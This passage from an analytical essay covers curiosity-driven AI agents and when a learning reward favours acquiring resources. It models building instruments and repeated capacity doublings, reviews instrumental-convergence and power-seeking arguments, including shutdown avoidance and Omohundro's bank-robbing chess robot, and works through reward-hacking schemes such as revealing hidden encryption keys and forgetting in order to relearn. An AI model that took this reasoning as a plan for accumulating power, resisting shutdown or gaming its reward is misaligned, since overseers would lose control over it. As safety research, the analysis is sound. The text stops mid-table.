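They also hid up to five cells of a 32-cell starting row before applying rule 30 four times, so the network had to infer what those cells could be. The measured structure rose with the number of hidden cells, but the compute needed to learn it grew exponentially, as if the network were checking every combination. Five cells have 32 combinations, while 50 would have about $10^{15}$. A task can therefore contain more to learn and still be a poor source of reward for any agent with a realistic compute budget.

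### Growth with compute, and an exception

Epiplexity typically grows with compute while time-bounded entropy falls, according to Finzi and colleagues. Their argument assumes that larger networks learn more from each example, and that enlarging only the network or only the training set brings diminishing returns. A learner with a bigger budget then does best with both a larger network and more training data, and usually extracts more structure. (The interactivity that Lewandowski and colleagues proposed as an objective also has a ceiling that rises with an agent's capacity.)

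Networks trained with little compute can miss this structure, as an experiment on chess records shows. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and on the same games with the position first. When the position comes first, the network has to infer the moves that led to it. At large compute budgets, networks trained in this order predicted the data less accurately but learned more structure. At small budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the networks were learning only surface statistics. After further training on new tasks, the position-first networks were better at judging which side was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles.

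The exception comes from rule 54, this time applied 64 times. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others predicted every fourth row along the way. For the direct predictors, epiplexity rose with compute as they learned to recognize more gliders and collisions. Beyond a certain compute budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, so they didn't need to recognize gliders and collisions.

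A curious agent could receive a large reward from such a drop. Suppose the catalog takes 5,000 bits and leaves 20,000 bits of errors, while the rule takes 300 bits and leaves none. Switching to the rule lowers epiplexity from 5,000 bits to 300, but it shortens the total description by 24,700 bits, all of which count toward a compression-progress reward. Afterwards, the same data can yield at most 300 more bits of reward, however much compute the agent acquires.

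Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon. A simulation of the basic laws of physics might in principle give a short description of natural data, but it would need far more compute than any physical learner could have. Knowledge can sometimes reduce the compute needed. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices has a lot to discover, but if it is also given the program's code, it can have much less left to learn.

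### Diminishing returns and fresh data

Finzi and colleagues also calculate how fast the structure grows. They use scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. For a network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

$$\mathcal L=E+\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{\beta}.$$

$E$ is the loss that training cannot remove, and the other constants depend on the kind of data. For language, a 2022 fit gives $\alpha\approx0.34$ and $\beta\approx0.28$. With these values, when compute is scarce relative to the data, structure grows as $T^{0.19}$, where $T$ is the number of operations.

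Under this formula, ten times the compute uncovers only about 55% more structure, and doubling the structure takes about 38 times the compute. After a tenfold increase, each further operation uncovers about 15% as much structure as one did before the increase. The exponent comes from the 2022 fit, not from new training runs, so it is only a rough guide to current systems.

With a fixed dataset, growth eventually stops. If the dataset has $\mathcal D$ tokens, the structure approaches

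$$S_\infty=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal D^{\,1-\beta}$$

as compute increases. Putting the constants for language into these formulas gives the following estimates, in billions of bits:

| Compute (operations) | Structure in 1 trillion tokens | Structure in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 39 | 90 |
| $10^{23}$ | 55 | 140 |
| $10^{24}$ | 70 | 220 |
| $10^{25}$ | 79 | 300 |
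| $10^{26}$ | 85 | 370 |
| No limit | 90 | 470 |

A learner with $10^{25}$ operations and a trillion tokens would gain only 5 or 6 billion bits from ten times the compute. It would gain about 220 billion bits from ten times the text, without any extra compute. With that larger dataset, the same tenfold increase in compute would add about 70 billion bits. Having more of either resource therefore gives the learner more reason to acquire the other.

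The absolute figures are probably several times too high, since they rely on the loss-curve estimate. They also assume that the additional text is as rich as the original, which nine more copies of the same library would not be.

Adaptive Data Optimization (Jiang et al., 2025), a method for training language models, already follows something like a learning-progress reward. It shifts training toward the parts of a dataset where the loss is falling fastest. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter network and 125 billion tokens, Finzi and colleagues estimate that it extracted more structure than ordinary sampling, and it also did better on other tasks. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that separate scaling laws for different kinds of data can predict these falls in loss well enough to guide data selection. Adaptive Data Optimization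 could choose only among data its designers had supplied, so the test shows that it favors learnable data but does not show it acquiring more.

### How long to keep computing

An agent studying a single object has to decide when more computing is no longer worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber approach this with complexity–runtime profiles. For an object $x$, written as a string of bits, let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps. The profile is the curve of $K^r(x)$ plotted against $r$. When $r is very small, the program has to contain a literal copy of the string. A larger $r$ allows shorter but slower programs, so the curve drops in jumps. It never rises, because a program that finishes within the old limit also finishes within a longer one.

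The stagnation length is the stretch since the last drop, measured in bits of model complexity, not hours. It determines how quickly the chance of another drop falls. Suppose the agent has considered all models up to 200 bits long, the last drop came from a 180-bit model, and the agent's best full description of the object takes 300 bits. The stagnation length is then 20 bits, and the best description is 100 bits longer than the longest models the agent has considered.

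How much progress the agent should expect also depends on its prior over objects. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three:

- The length prior depends only on how long the string is, as if a monkey had typed the string at random.
- The algorithmic prior is the one behind Solomonoff induction, which favors strings with short programs.
- The speed prior penalizes long running times as well as long programs.

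With a 100-bit gap, an agent using the length prior expects another drop to shorten the description by only about 2 bits. An agent using the algorithmic prior expects a drop of 50 bits, which is 25 times as large, and considers a drop about 99 times as likely, so its expected progress is $99\times25=2{,}475$ times as large. For a gap of $g$ bits, the ratio is about $g(g-1)/4$.

The expected progress can still be tiny. With a stagnation length of 20 bits, and leaving out factors that the theory doesn't specify, the agent expects about 0.000004 bits of progress under the length prior and 0.009 bits under the algorithmic prior. About half of the remaining chance of progress lies in the next bit of model complexity, and 97% lies in the next five. Under the speed prior, the agent expects almost no progress, because it would already have found any quick way to shorten the description.

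A serious caveat to these results is that most of the runtimes in the theory are physically impossible, because Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert model complexity into runtime with the busy beaver function. This function gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. They suspect that these extreme runtimes partly explain why the speed prior is so pessimistic.

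They therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems (about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs), with a limit of 100,000 steps per program. Recent progress again predicted further progress, especially under the algorithmic prior, and the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. Under the speed prior, the prospects for further progress were better than in the theory. These experiments show that the pattern doesn't depend on impossibly long runtimes, but such tiny programs are weak evidence about neural networks that learn from natural data.

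Natural data may be more rewarding. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things and the weather may contain regularities at many levels, so that each discovery leads to another. A long history of progress would then be a better sign of further progress than a single recent success. They haven't yet found a formal prior that favors data with this structure.

A faster processor moves the agent along the same curve in less time. Suppose the next drop will yield 100 bits after 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent values it at about 13 bits today. If a new processor halves the wait, the value rises to about 37 bits. An agent that doesn't discount and has unlimited time would gain nothing from the speed if it had only this one object to study. A faster agent reaches the long flat part of the curve sooner, which gives it a motive to look for a new object, and it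 may need better sensors or more reach to find one.

### Planning what to observe

The data processing inequality applies to data the agent already has. It doesn't limit how much information the agent can gain by choosing its next observations well. An agent that draws every correct conclusion from its data, but has limited compute for planning, can therefore raise its expected information gain with a faster processor.

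Planning exploration takes a lot of compute. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite 2011 work by Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber on optimal Bayesian exploration, where the compute needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With four actions and two possible observations at each step, every further step multiplies the number of branches by eight, so a thousand times the compute adds only about three steps. Searching 100 steps ahead, enough to foresee the completion of the telescope in the first section, would involve about $2\times10^{90}$ branches.

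Even so, a small increase in compute can sometimes make a large difference. Suppose the agent in the locked room needs five steps to make a key and open the door, and a sixth to look outside, where it could learn up to 7 bits. If it can examine 100,000 branches, it can search only five steps ahead and finds no reason to make the key. With three times the compute, it can search six steps ahead and finds the plan, though tripling the compute again wouldn't add a seventh step. Extra compute can therefore lead an agent to seek other resources that it had ignored.

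Practical agents replace the full search with learned estimates of where they will make progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list several reasons why such estimates are hard to learn. The target keeps changing as the agent learns. Measuring the progress from a single object may take a full round of training, and when the agent learns from many samples at once, it can't easily tell which ones helped. Learning these estimates uses compute the agent could have spent learning about the objects themselves.

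## When acquiring resources pays better than learning with what one has

An agent that would learn faster with a telescope still has to spend time building one, and it could spend that time learning with its own eyes. It may therefore learn more by not building the telescope, even if having one could only help.

### A detour of 100 steps

Suppose an agent learns 1 bit per step and has $R$ bits left to learn. It can stop learning for 100 steps and build an instrument that doubles its rate to 2 bits per step. With $R=1{,}000$, the agent learns the following amounts by its horizon:

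| Steps available | Learn at once | Build first |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 bits | 100 bits |
| 200 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 500 | 500 bits | 800 bits |
| 600 | 600 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

After spending 100 steps building the instrument, the agent needs another 100 steps with it to catch up, so building helps the agent learn more only if the horizon is longer than 200 steps. The horizon must also be shorter than $R$ steps, because otherwise the agent would learn everything without the instrument. If 200 bits or fewer remain, no horizon meets both conditions.

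Discounting gives an agent a reason to hurry even when it has unlimited time. Learning at once is worth $(1-\gamma^R)/(1-\gamma)$ bits today. Building first is worth $2\gamma^{100}(1-\gamma^{R/2})/(1-\gamma)$, because the reward starts 100 steps late and then arrives twice as fast. With $\gamma=0.999$ and 1,000 bits left, building wins by about 712 to 632. With only 100 bits left, it loses by about 88 to 95. Dividing both formulas by what they have in common shows that building pays when

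$$1+\gamma^{R/2}<2\gamma^{100}.$$

| Discount factor | Bits that must remain for building to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | No amount is enough |
| 0.995 | About 620 |
| 0.999 | About 422 |
| 0.9999 | About 402 |

The first row counts against the claim that a rich world always makes a curious agent acquisitive. With $\gamma=0.99$, the right side of the inequality is 0.73, so the agent won't build this instrument even with an endless supply of things to learn. The other rows give some support to the self-limiting argument. An agent with $\gamma=0.999$ loses its motive to build while it still has about 422 bits left to learn.

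In practice the agent has to guess how many bits remain. It loses about 7 bits of discounted reward if it builds when only 100 remain, but about 80 if it doesn't build when 1,000 remain. If it must decide now and these are the only two possibilities, it should build if it thinks the larger figure has at least an 8% chance of being right.

The model assumes that twice as many observations yield twice as many bits, which favors building first. This is roughly true for an agent that keeps moving on to fresh material. For a single signal with ten unknown parameters, total information grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, so the benefit of building first is much smaller. Over 500 steps, making 800 observations instead of 500 adds about 3.4 bits, compared with 300 in the original model. The break-even horizon is still 200 steps, because an agent with a longer horizon still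 makes more observations by building first.

A faster instrument is most useful at the beginning, but an agent can delay extending its reach until it has learned what is at hand. Suppose it learns 1 bit per step, has 1,000 bits at hand, and could spend 100 steps making a key to a room with another 1,000 bits, without changing its learning rate. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.999$, its discounted total is about 632 bits if it never makes the key and about 782 if it makes the key immediately. The total rises to about 843 if it learns the first 1,000 bits before making the key, because the work then delays only the second thousand.

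### Repeated doublings

Now suppose that every further 100 steps of building doubles the agent's rate again, and that the agent wants to learn a million bits as soon as possible. With $n$ doublings it needs

$$100n+\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^n}$$

steps. Without building, that is a million steps. The best plan is 13 doublings, which take 1,300 steps and leave only 122 steps of learning. The thirteenth saves 122 steps for a cost of 100, but a fourteenth would save only 61. The agent spends 91% of its time building and ends with 8,192 times its original capacity.

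The entropy bound holds in this example, since the agent can't learn more than a million bits however much it builds. A bounded total reward can therefore still favor large-scale accumulation. The number of doublings rises slowly with the amount to learn, from 3 for a thousand bits to 23 for a billion, but each one doubles the agent's resources.

It is optimistic to assume that every doubling takes the same number of steps. If the agent gains capacity by adding identical telescopes that each take 100 steps to build, the second doubling takes twice as long as the first, the third four times as long, and so on. The best number of doublings for a million bits then drops to 7. The agent needs about 20,500 steps, spends 62% of them building, and ends with 128 times its original capacity.

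Suppose the supply of things to learn is endless and every doubling takes the same time. With $\gamma=0.999$, each doubling then multiplies the value of the agent's future learning by $2\times0.905=1.81$, where the factor 0.905 is the discount for the delay. The agent always does better by building once more before it starts to learn, so if it follows this reasoning it never learns anything. In this version of the model, only a finite supply of things to learn stops the agent from building, because further doublings eventually stop being worth the delay.

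### How small a remainder can motivate

An agent that is 99.9% sure of one of two hypotheses has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty left. If it maximizes expected reward, is rewarded only for gaining information, and faces no penalty for time or effort, it would build a large instrument to gain those 0.011 bits if it had no other way to get them. Even a reward this small is enough because the agent only compares its options, and multiplying every reward by a thousand would leave its choices unchanged.

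Imperfect tests never reduce uncertainty to exactly zero. Suppose the agent starts at even odds between two hypotheses and uses a sensor that is right 90% of the time. When one hypothesis has six more readings in its favor than the other, about 0.00004 bits of uncertainty remain, and another reading still has a positive expected information gain.

A small penalty on each step removes the motive. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.001 bits, a 20-step project to gain the last 0.011 bits loses the agent 0.02 bits, more than it gains. A competing reward has the same effect. An agent that weights bits and task reward equally, and can earn 0.02 per step from its task, won't give up even one step for 0.011 bits.

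This protection can be temporary. In BayesExp, for example, the threshold for exploring falls over time. If the threshold is $1/\sqrt t$, a remainder of 0.011 bits is too small to trigger exploration at first, but it exceeds the threshold after about 7,700 steps if the agent could still settle the question within its planning horizon.

So a fading reward restrains an agent only if the agent also has something to lose by pursuing it. When the expected gain is exactly zero, an agent with nothing to lose is indifferent between keeping the resources it holds and giving them up.

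### Agents that look only a few steps ahead

In the model, a step of building earns nothing and a step of learning earns 1 bit, so the robot on the play mat, which looks only one step ahead, never starts to build. To start, it would have to look more than 200 steps ahead. Looking 100 steps ahead wouldn't be enough, because those steps would cover all of the building and none of the benefit.

Running out of things to learn doesn't make the robot invest either. Building would earn zero at the next step, the same as doing nothing, so the robot might take one building step by chance but would have no reason to take another. If it chose between the two at random and any interruption ruined the work, it would complete 100 building steps in a row about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

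Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate the long-run value of an action from experience, which lets them credit an early step with a reward that comes much later. They usually need to have received the reward at least once to do this. When the reward is for learning, the estimate is out of date by then, because the agent has already learned part of what it could learn from the telescope.

Some measures of progress can also make new equipment look harmful. Suppose a robot keeps one average of all its prediction errors and is rewarded for the drop in that average over 15 trials, the interval Oudeyer and colleagues used. A new camera raises the average error from 0.01 to 0.40, and the robot then learns until the error settles at 0.05. The initial rise counts as negative progress, so the total reward is $15\times(0.01-0.05)=-0.6$, although the robot has learned a great deal. Keeping separate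 records for separate activities, as Oudeyer and colleagues did, avoids this penalty.

A short-sighted robot might still acquire resources if it learned something at each step. It could learn to use a tool because its predictions about the tool were improving, and so extend its reach without planning to.

### Resources for almost any goal

Omohundro (2008) argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, whatever their goals, will have drives that include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

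*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. Its apparently harmless goal therefore gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. According to the article, agents will also prefer to acquire resources quickly, so that they can use them for longer and get them before anyone else does. This reasoning applies better to the model's faster instrument than to its key, unless a rival might take the key first.

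*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help them achieve many different final goals in many situations. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, better technology and more resources.

They also include better reasoning, but Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek cognitive improvements that wouldn't help it achieve its goals, since it may not value knowledge for its own sake. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent rewarded for learning does value knowledge for its own sake, so it could want cognitive improvements that serve no other goal.

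Bostrom expects an advanced agent without serious rivals to keep acquiring resources even if each addition helps only a little, because expansion could take very little effort. After launching one successful self-reproducing spacecraft, the agent could colonize much of the observable universe with little further effort.

In the model, building the instrument stops all learning for 100 steps, so over 150 steps the agent learns 100 bits if it builds and 150 if it doesn't. If the agent could build the same instrument with 1% of its capacity and keep learning with the rest, it would learn 199 bits by building. Agents with much shorter horizons therefore also have a reason to acquire resources when doing so takes little of their capacity.

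Even a finite goal might not prevent expansion. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then check again. Each check brings much less benefit than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. The same reasoning leads an agent that faces no penalty for continuing to pursue the last 0.011 bits.

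Bostrom also describes when the motive fails. Agents without technology for acquiring or using resources with little effort may often find that the investment isn't worthwhile, and a late starter may find that competitors have taken everything within reach. An agent with a very high discount rate may have less reason to develop new technology.

He argues that discounting alone would not make an expanding agent stop at some later date. The rewards from a spacecraft launched in 100 million years count for almost nothing today, but so do the resources spent launching it, and the balance between the two stays about the same. This argument depends on additional resources remaining as useful as before. For a curious agent with a finite amount to learn, another spacecraft becomes less useful as the remaining uncertainty shrinks, and at some point it may not be worth launching even if that takes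 few resources.

Schmidhuber, the main advocate of compression progress, expects AI to expand on a similar scale. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a speech in which he predicted that AIs would notice that most resources are in space, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. They would then set their own goals and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

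According to TelecomTV, the prediction is based on where the energy is, not on a reward for learning. Whether a curious agent would expand this way depends on its discounting and on how much it would learn at each stage of the journey. At a discount factor of 0.999 per year, a reward 100,000 years away is worth less than $10^{-43}$ of the same reward today. But a reward from a star four light-years away loses less than 1% of its value while the signal returns at the speed of light. An agent could spread from star to star if the reward from each one made up for what the agent gave up to get there, even if it never gave any weight to the distant parts of the galaxy.

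### What the power-seeking theorems cover

The informal argument about almost any goal leaves open what fraction of goals it covers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved results about this for Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states and actions where each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The reward depends only on the state. They define the power of a state $s$ as

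$$\text{power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $R$ is a reward function chosen at random and $V_R^*(s)$ is the most discounted reward an agent can expect from that state. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely being there at the start. If every state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. If the agent can settle either where it is or in a neighboring state, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards.

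Unlike empowerment, this quantity depends on rewards.

The theorems concern how many rearrangements of a reward function make an action optimal. Suppose going left leads to room A forever, while going right lets the agent settle in either B or C. The rooms have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. The highest reward is in A in two of the six possible arrangements and in B or C in the other four, so going right is optimal twice as often. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements where the two actions differ. Shutdown is like room A, a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal for most rearrangements.

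Turner and colleagues prove results about options, but only suspect that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount factor is close to 1. They also give an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. If the agent cares only about the next step and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, it no longer tends to go right, because the first rooms on the left and right are equally likely to have the higher reward.

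Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The newer theorems cover any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes, even if it isn't optimal.

Turner and colleagues mention that people may not know a future agent's intrinsic motivation in advance. But their framework doesn't naturally represent a reward that depends on what the agent has already learned. For example, a curious agent gets a reward the first time it visits a room with 3 bits to learn and nothing on later visits, although the room hasn't changed, so a fixed reward for being in that room can't reproduce this pattern.

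The usual fix is to include the agent's beliefs in the state, so that entering the room uninformed and entering it informed are different states. The reward can then be a fixed function again, but rearranging its values produces functions that reward the agent for staying ignorant or reward it forever for a fact it learned long ago. What most of these functions favor is therefore weak evidence of what the learning reward favors.

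The results about average reward are even less informative here. An agent with finite prior entropy can expect only a finite total information gain, so its average reward per step tends to zero under every policy. By that standard, all policies are equally good, including immediate shutdown. Turner and colleagues also leave partially observable environments to future work, although hidden facts are often what a curious agent is rewarded for learning.

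### Objections and a partial defense

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophic risk needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

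Thorstad's bank example is less reassuring about an ideal agent rewarded only for learning, because that reward doesn't include fairness. The example applies better to agents that also have other goals. Thorstad also notes that artificial agents may not be well described as optimizing goals at all. This objection applies equally to the investment model.

Thorstad argues against the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave, and where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearranged reward functions favor going there over staying in the ordinary rooms. Someone could object that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

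An information-gain agent would be attracted by how much it could learn, not by the number of states. A single unfamiliar room may therefore attract it more than a thousand identical rooms it already knows, from which it would learn nothing. Dreamland would attract it only if the network held more to learn than the alternatives.

Thorstad's other main objection to the theorems is that a rearranged reward function doesn't govern how an agent behaves. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. Counting rearrangements could still be useful if training were likely to produce the rearranged values by accident, but Thorstad argues that intelligent agents with reasonable training needn't have such arbitrary values. If designers have chosen a reward for learning and the agent actually pursues it, one can work out what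 that reward favors without counting rearrangements.

He also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that advanced agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow argues, however, that disempowering humans could remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. A curious agent that learns from humans has a similar reason not to disempower them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the power-seeking claim. He criticizes the earlier theorems for relying on special environments and on goals that are discounted sums of separate rewards. In his model, agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and may assign any utilities to the final outcomes. An agent's goal can therefore be to learn, if the description of an outcome includes what the agent has learned.

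Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does, and more. Free information increases power in roughly this sense because an agent can always ignore it, and Tarsney uses this to connect his argument with Good's theorem. In the strongest case, the more powerful position lets the agent shift the probabilities further in every direction, so any expected-utility maximizer that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will prefer it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute might have this effect, though he acknowledges that this is a considerable idealization.

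His main caveat is that real options seldom satisfy these conditions, because almost every choice rules something out. In the 100-step detour, for example, an agent with 150 steps left that builds the instrument can learn at most 100 bits and gives up the chance to learn 150. The instrument increases its rate of learning but doesn't widen its range of outcomes.

An agent may take risks to gain power when that power would help it learn more. With a horizon of 500 steps and 1,000 bits to learn, building the instrument first yields 800 bits, while learning at once yields 500. The agent should therefore build even if there is a 37% chance that an accident will destroy it before it learns anything. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it should accept no risk, because it would learn all 1,000 bits without the instrument.

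Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but that it may be of little use for predicting what agents will do unless we know their goals. He expects it to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Drives to economize

An agent can also get more learning out of the resources it has. Steunebrink, Koutník, Schmidhuber and colleagues propose this in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*. They want machines to have drives to use less energy, time and input (the observations a machine receives). In their terms, using less energy for a task makes a machine more efficient, and using less time makes it more effective. Compressing its input amounts to learning, and curiosity is the drive to do this.

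Their example is a person who learns to tie shoelaces and at first takes ten seconds. Practice can reduce this to three seconds without adding any knowledge, because the brain stores the skill in a faster form. A program can similarly translate a slow routine into faster code. The translation itself uses resources, so Steunebrink and colleagues would reserve it for routines that have proved useful and reliable.

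Whether such drives discourage acquisition depends on which resource the agent is penalized for using. Suppose the agent has 1,000 bits to learn and no deadline, and that each step at its original speed carries an energy penalty of 0.1 bits, whether it is learning or building. Doubling its speed also doubles its energy use per step.

| Plan | Bits learned minus energy cost |
|---|---|
| Learn at once | 900 |
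| Spend 100 steps doubling speed | 890 |
| Spend 100 steps halving energy use | 940 |

With these penalties, the agent prefers efficiency to greater capacity. If it instead loses 0.1 bits for every time step, regardless of how much energy it uses, doubling its speed shortens the project from 1,000 steps to 600 and raises the net total from 900 bits to 940. A penalty on time can therefore lead an agent to acquire equipment that it would reject under a penalty on energy.

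Using existing resources more efficiently also has physical limits. Steunebrink and colleagues note that many motors have a maximum speed, so better code can't move a robot's arm faster than its motors allow. Going faster would require a different arm.

Their machines can also obtain more of each resource. Work brings more energy, play brings more input, and "dreaming" makes time by processing stored experience and speeding up skills while the machine is disconnected from its surroundings. They recommend that a human supervise play, within reach of a switch that turns off a delicate robot. The proposal is a design, and they cite only unpublished preliminary results from a prototype, so it offers little evidence about how much such machines would acquire. However, Steunebrink and colleagues say that one advantage of saving energy and time is that the machine can use them for more exploration.

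## Earning the reward from self-made material

A telescope is useful to a curious agent only if the agent must learn about the outside world to earn its reward. Under some definitions of the reward, the agent can earn as much or more by making its own material and learning from that.

Learning from self-made material can be sensible. Mathematicians learn from problems they invent, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber hope for a system that alternates between learning from data and generating new data to learn from, without anyone choosing its data. They warn that the naive version, repeatedly training a language model on its own output, makes the model worse, which is known as "model collapse". A different problem arises if the agent can make material that brings a huge reward but teaches it almost nothing.

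### Hidden keys

A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a random starting number, the seed, into a much longer string that appears random. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Steve Rayhawk with an objection based on such programs. Someone picks a seed of $n$ bits and generates a string of $2^n$ bits. A learner with limited compute sees only noise and needs about $2^n$ bits to store it. Then the learner reads the seed. It can now store the seed and the generator instead, which take up roughly $n$ bits, and it earns compression progress for the bits saved. Increasing $n$ can make the reward arbitrarily large, even though most people would find the string very dull.

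Yudkowsky describes a similar objection in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At an early Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as a goal for AI, arguing that science and art both compress what we observe (a 2009 blog post by The New Atlantis covers his talk at that year's summit). Yudkowsky replied from the audience that an agent could earn the most reward by building something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. If the cipher combines the message with pseudorandom digits, encrypting a string of zeros produces those digits unchanged, so this is Rayhawk's example with the key as the seed.

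Yudkowsky calls this the maximum of the reward, and a simple limit supports his claim. If the agent never uses a description longer than a plain list of its data, it can save at most 1 bit for each bit it has observed. The encryption device comes very close to that limit. Most natural data would fall well short of it, because some of the data is noise and the agent could predict some of it from the start.

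The key also ranks high under Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory. They distinguish objects that are random to the agent, objects with regularities of their own, and objects that make something the agent has already stored easier to describe. They consider the last kind the most interesting, and a key that unlocks a long encrypted record is an extreme case. An agent that judged only by past progress would give up on the encrypted record, because it yields no progress until the key appears. But they also expect a mature agent to learn which kinds of material tend to lead to progress, and after a few rounds with the device it would know that encrypted records do.

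Yudkowsky argues more broadly that designers can't foresee every way of earning a reward. An agent with few options may do real science during its development and build the encryption device only after an upgrade lets it think of one. Its good behavior before the upgrade would then be weak evidence of how it will behave afterward.

### A 256-bit key and a gigabyte of data

Suppose a device picks a 256-bit key at random, uses it to encrypt a gigabyte of zeros (8 billion bits), and shows the agent the result and then the key. The agent knows this procedure in advance, but not the key. If the decryption program takes 10,000 bits, the new description of the encrypted data is 10,256 bits long, and the agent earns 7,999,989,744 bits of compression progress.

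The agent's expected information gain is at most 256 bits, about 31 million times less than the compression reward, because the key was the only thing it didn't know. With two gigabytes of zeros instead of one, the compression reward doubles and the information gain stays at 256 bits. An ideal Bayesian would gain those bits from the first few hundred digits of the stream, since only one key fits them, and would learn nothing when the device revealed the key. The robot on the play mat, which compares errors 15 trials apart, would earn 15 × 0.50 = 7.5 if its error fell from 0.50 to zero, however long the stream had been.

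The agent earns nothing if it already knows the key, because its compressor can then describe the stream from the beginning as zeros encrypted with that key, leaving no compression progress to reward. The agent therefore needs a device that generates the key without revealing it, for instance from electronic noise. Choosing a key and forgetting it would be harder in Schmidhuber's design, where the agent stores all its actions, including typing in the key.

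Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts running time. If the agent ignores running time, a short program can try every possible key until one reproduces the first few hundred digits, and then generate the rest. This program takes about as many bits as one that contains the key, so seeing the key saves no bits.

Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so that halving the time is worth one bit. For a stream of $2^n$ bits, Looks finds that the key saves only about $\log_2 n$ bits under this measure, or 8 bits with a 256-bit key. The saving is small because writing out such a stream takes almost as long as trying every key. For a gigabyte, which is far shorter, the search counts as 256 bits for the stored digits plus about 264 for the time, leaving out the fixed parts of the programs. The program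 with the key counts as 256 plus 33. The key therefore saves about 231 bits, still far fewer than the gigabyte's 8 billion.

Neither measure helps much in practice, because the agent can't run the search, which would take more than $10^{57}$ years at a trillion keys per second. Schmidhuber's reward compares compressors the agent actually has, so a real agent would start from the plain list and collect the full 8 billion bits when it saw the key. Looks accepts this and notes that Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents that can't try every seed.

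### Forgetting in order to relearn

An agent could also try to earn the same reward twice by damaging its model and then repairing it. Whether this works depends on how the designer defines progress. In the earlier example of 1,000 sensor readings, the agent earned 594 bits for finding a rule. Under Schmidhuber's difference formula, it would lose 594 bits for forgetting the rule and earn them back for relearning it, so it would gain nothing overall.

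The formula does leave a gap, because the history can grow between forgetting and relearning. Suppose the agent forgets the rule, collects 10,000 more readings of the same kind, and then relearns it. The plain list is now 11,000 bits long and the description with the rule about 3,270, so relearning earns 7,730 bits. Forgetting lost the agent 594 bits, so it ends up 7,136 bits ahead. If it had remembered the rule, the new readings would have earned it nothing.

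The table compares this with other definitions. In the last two rows, an agent goes from being 50% sure of one of two hypotheses to 99% sure, and back.

| Definition | Learn | Forget | Relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved, same history | 594 | −594 | 594 |
| Bits saved, 10,000 readings added before relearning | 594 | −594 | 7,730 |
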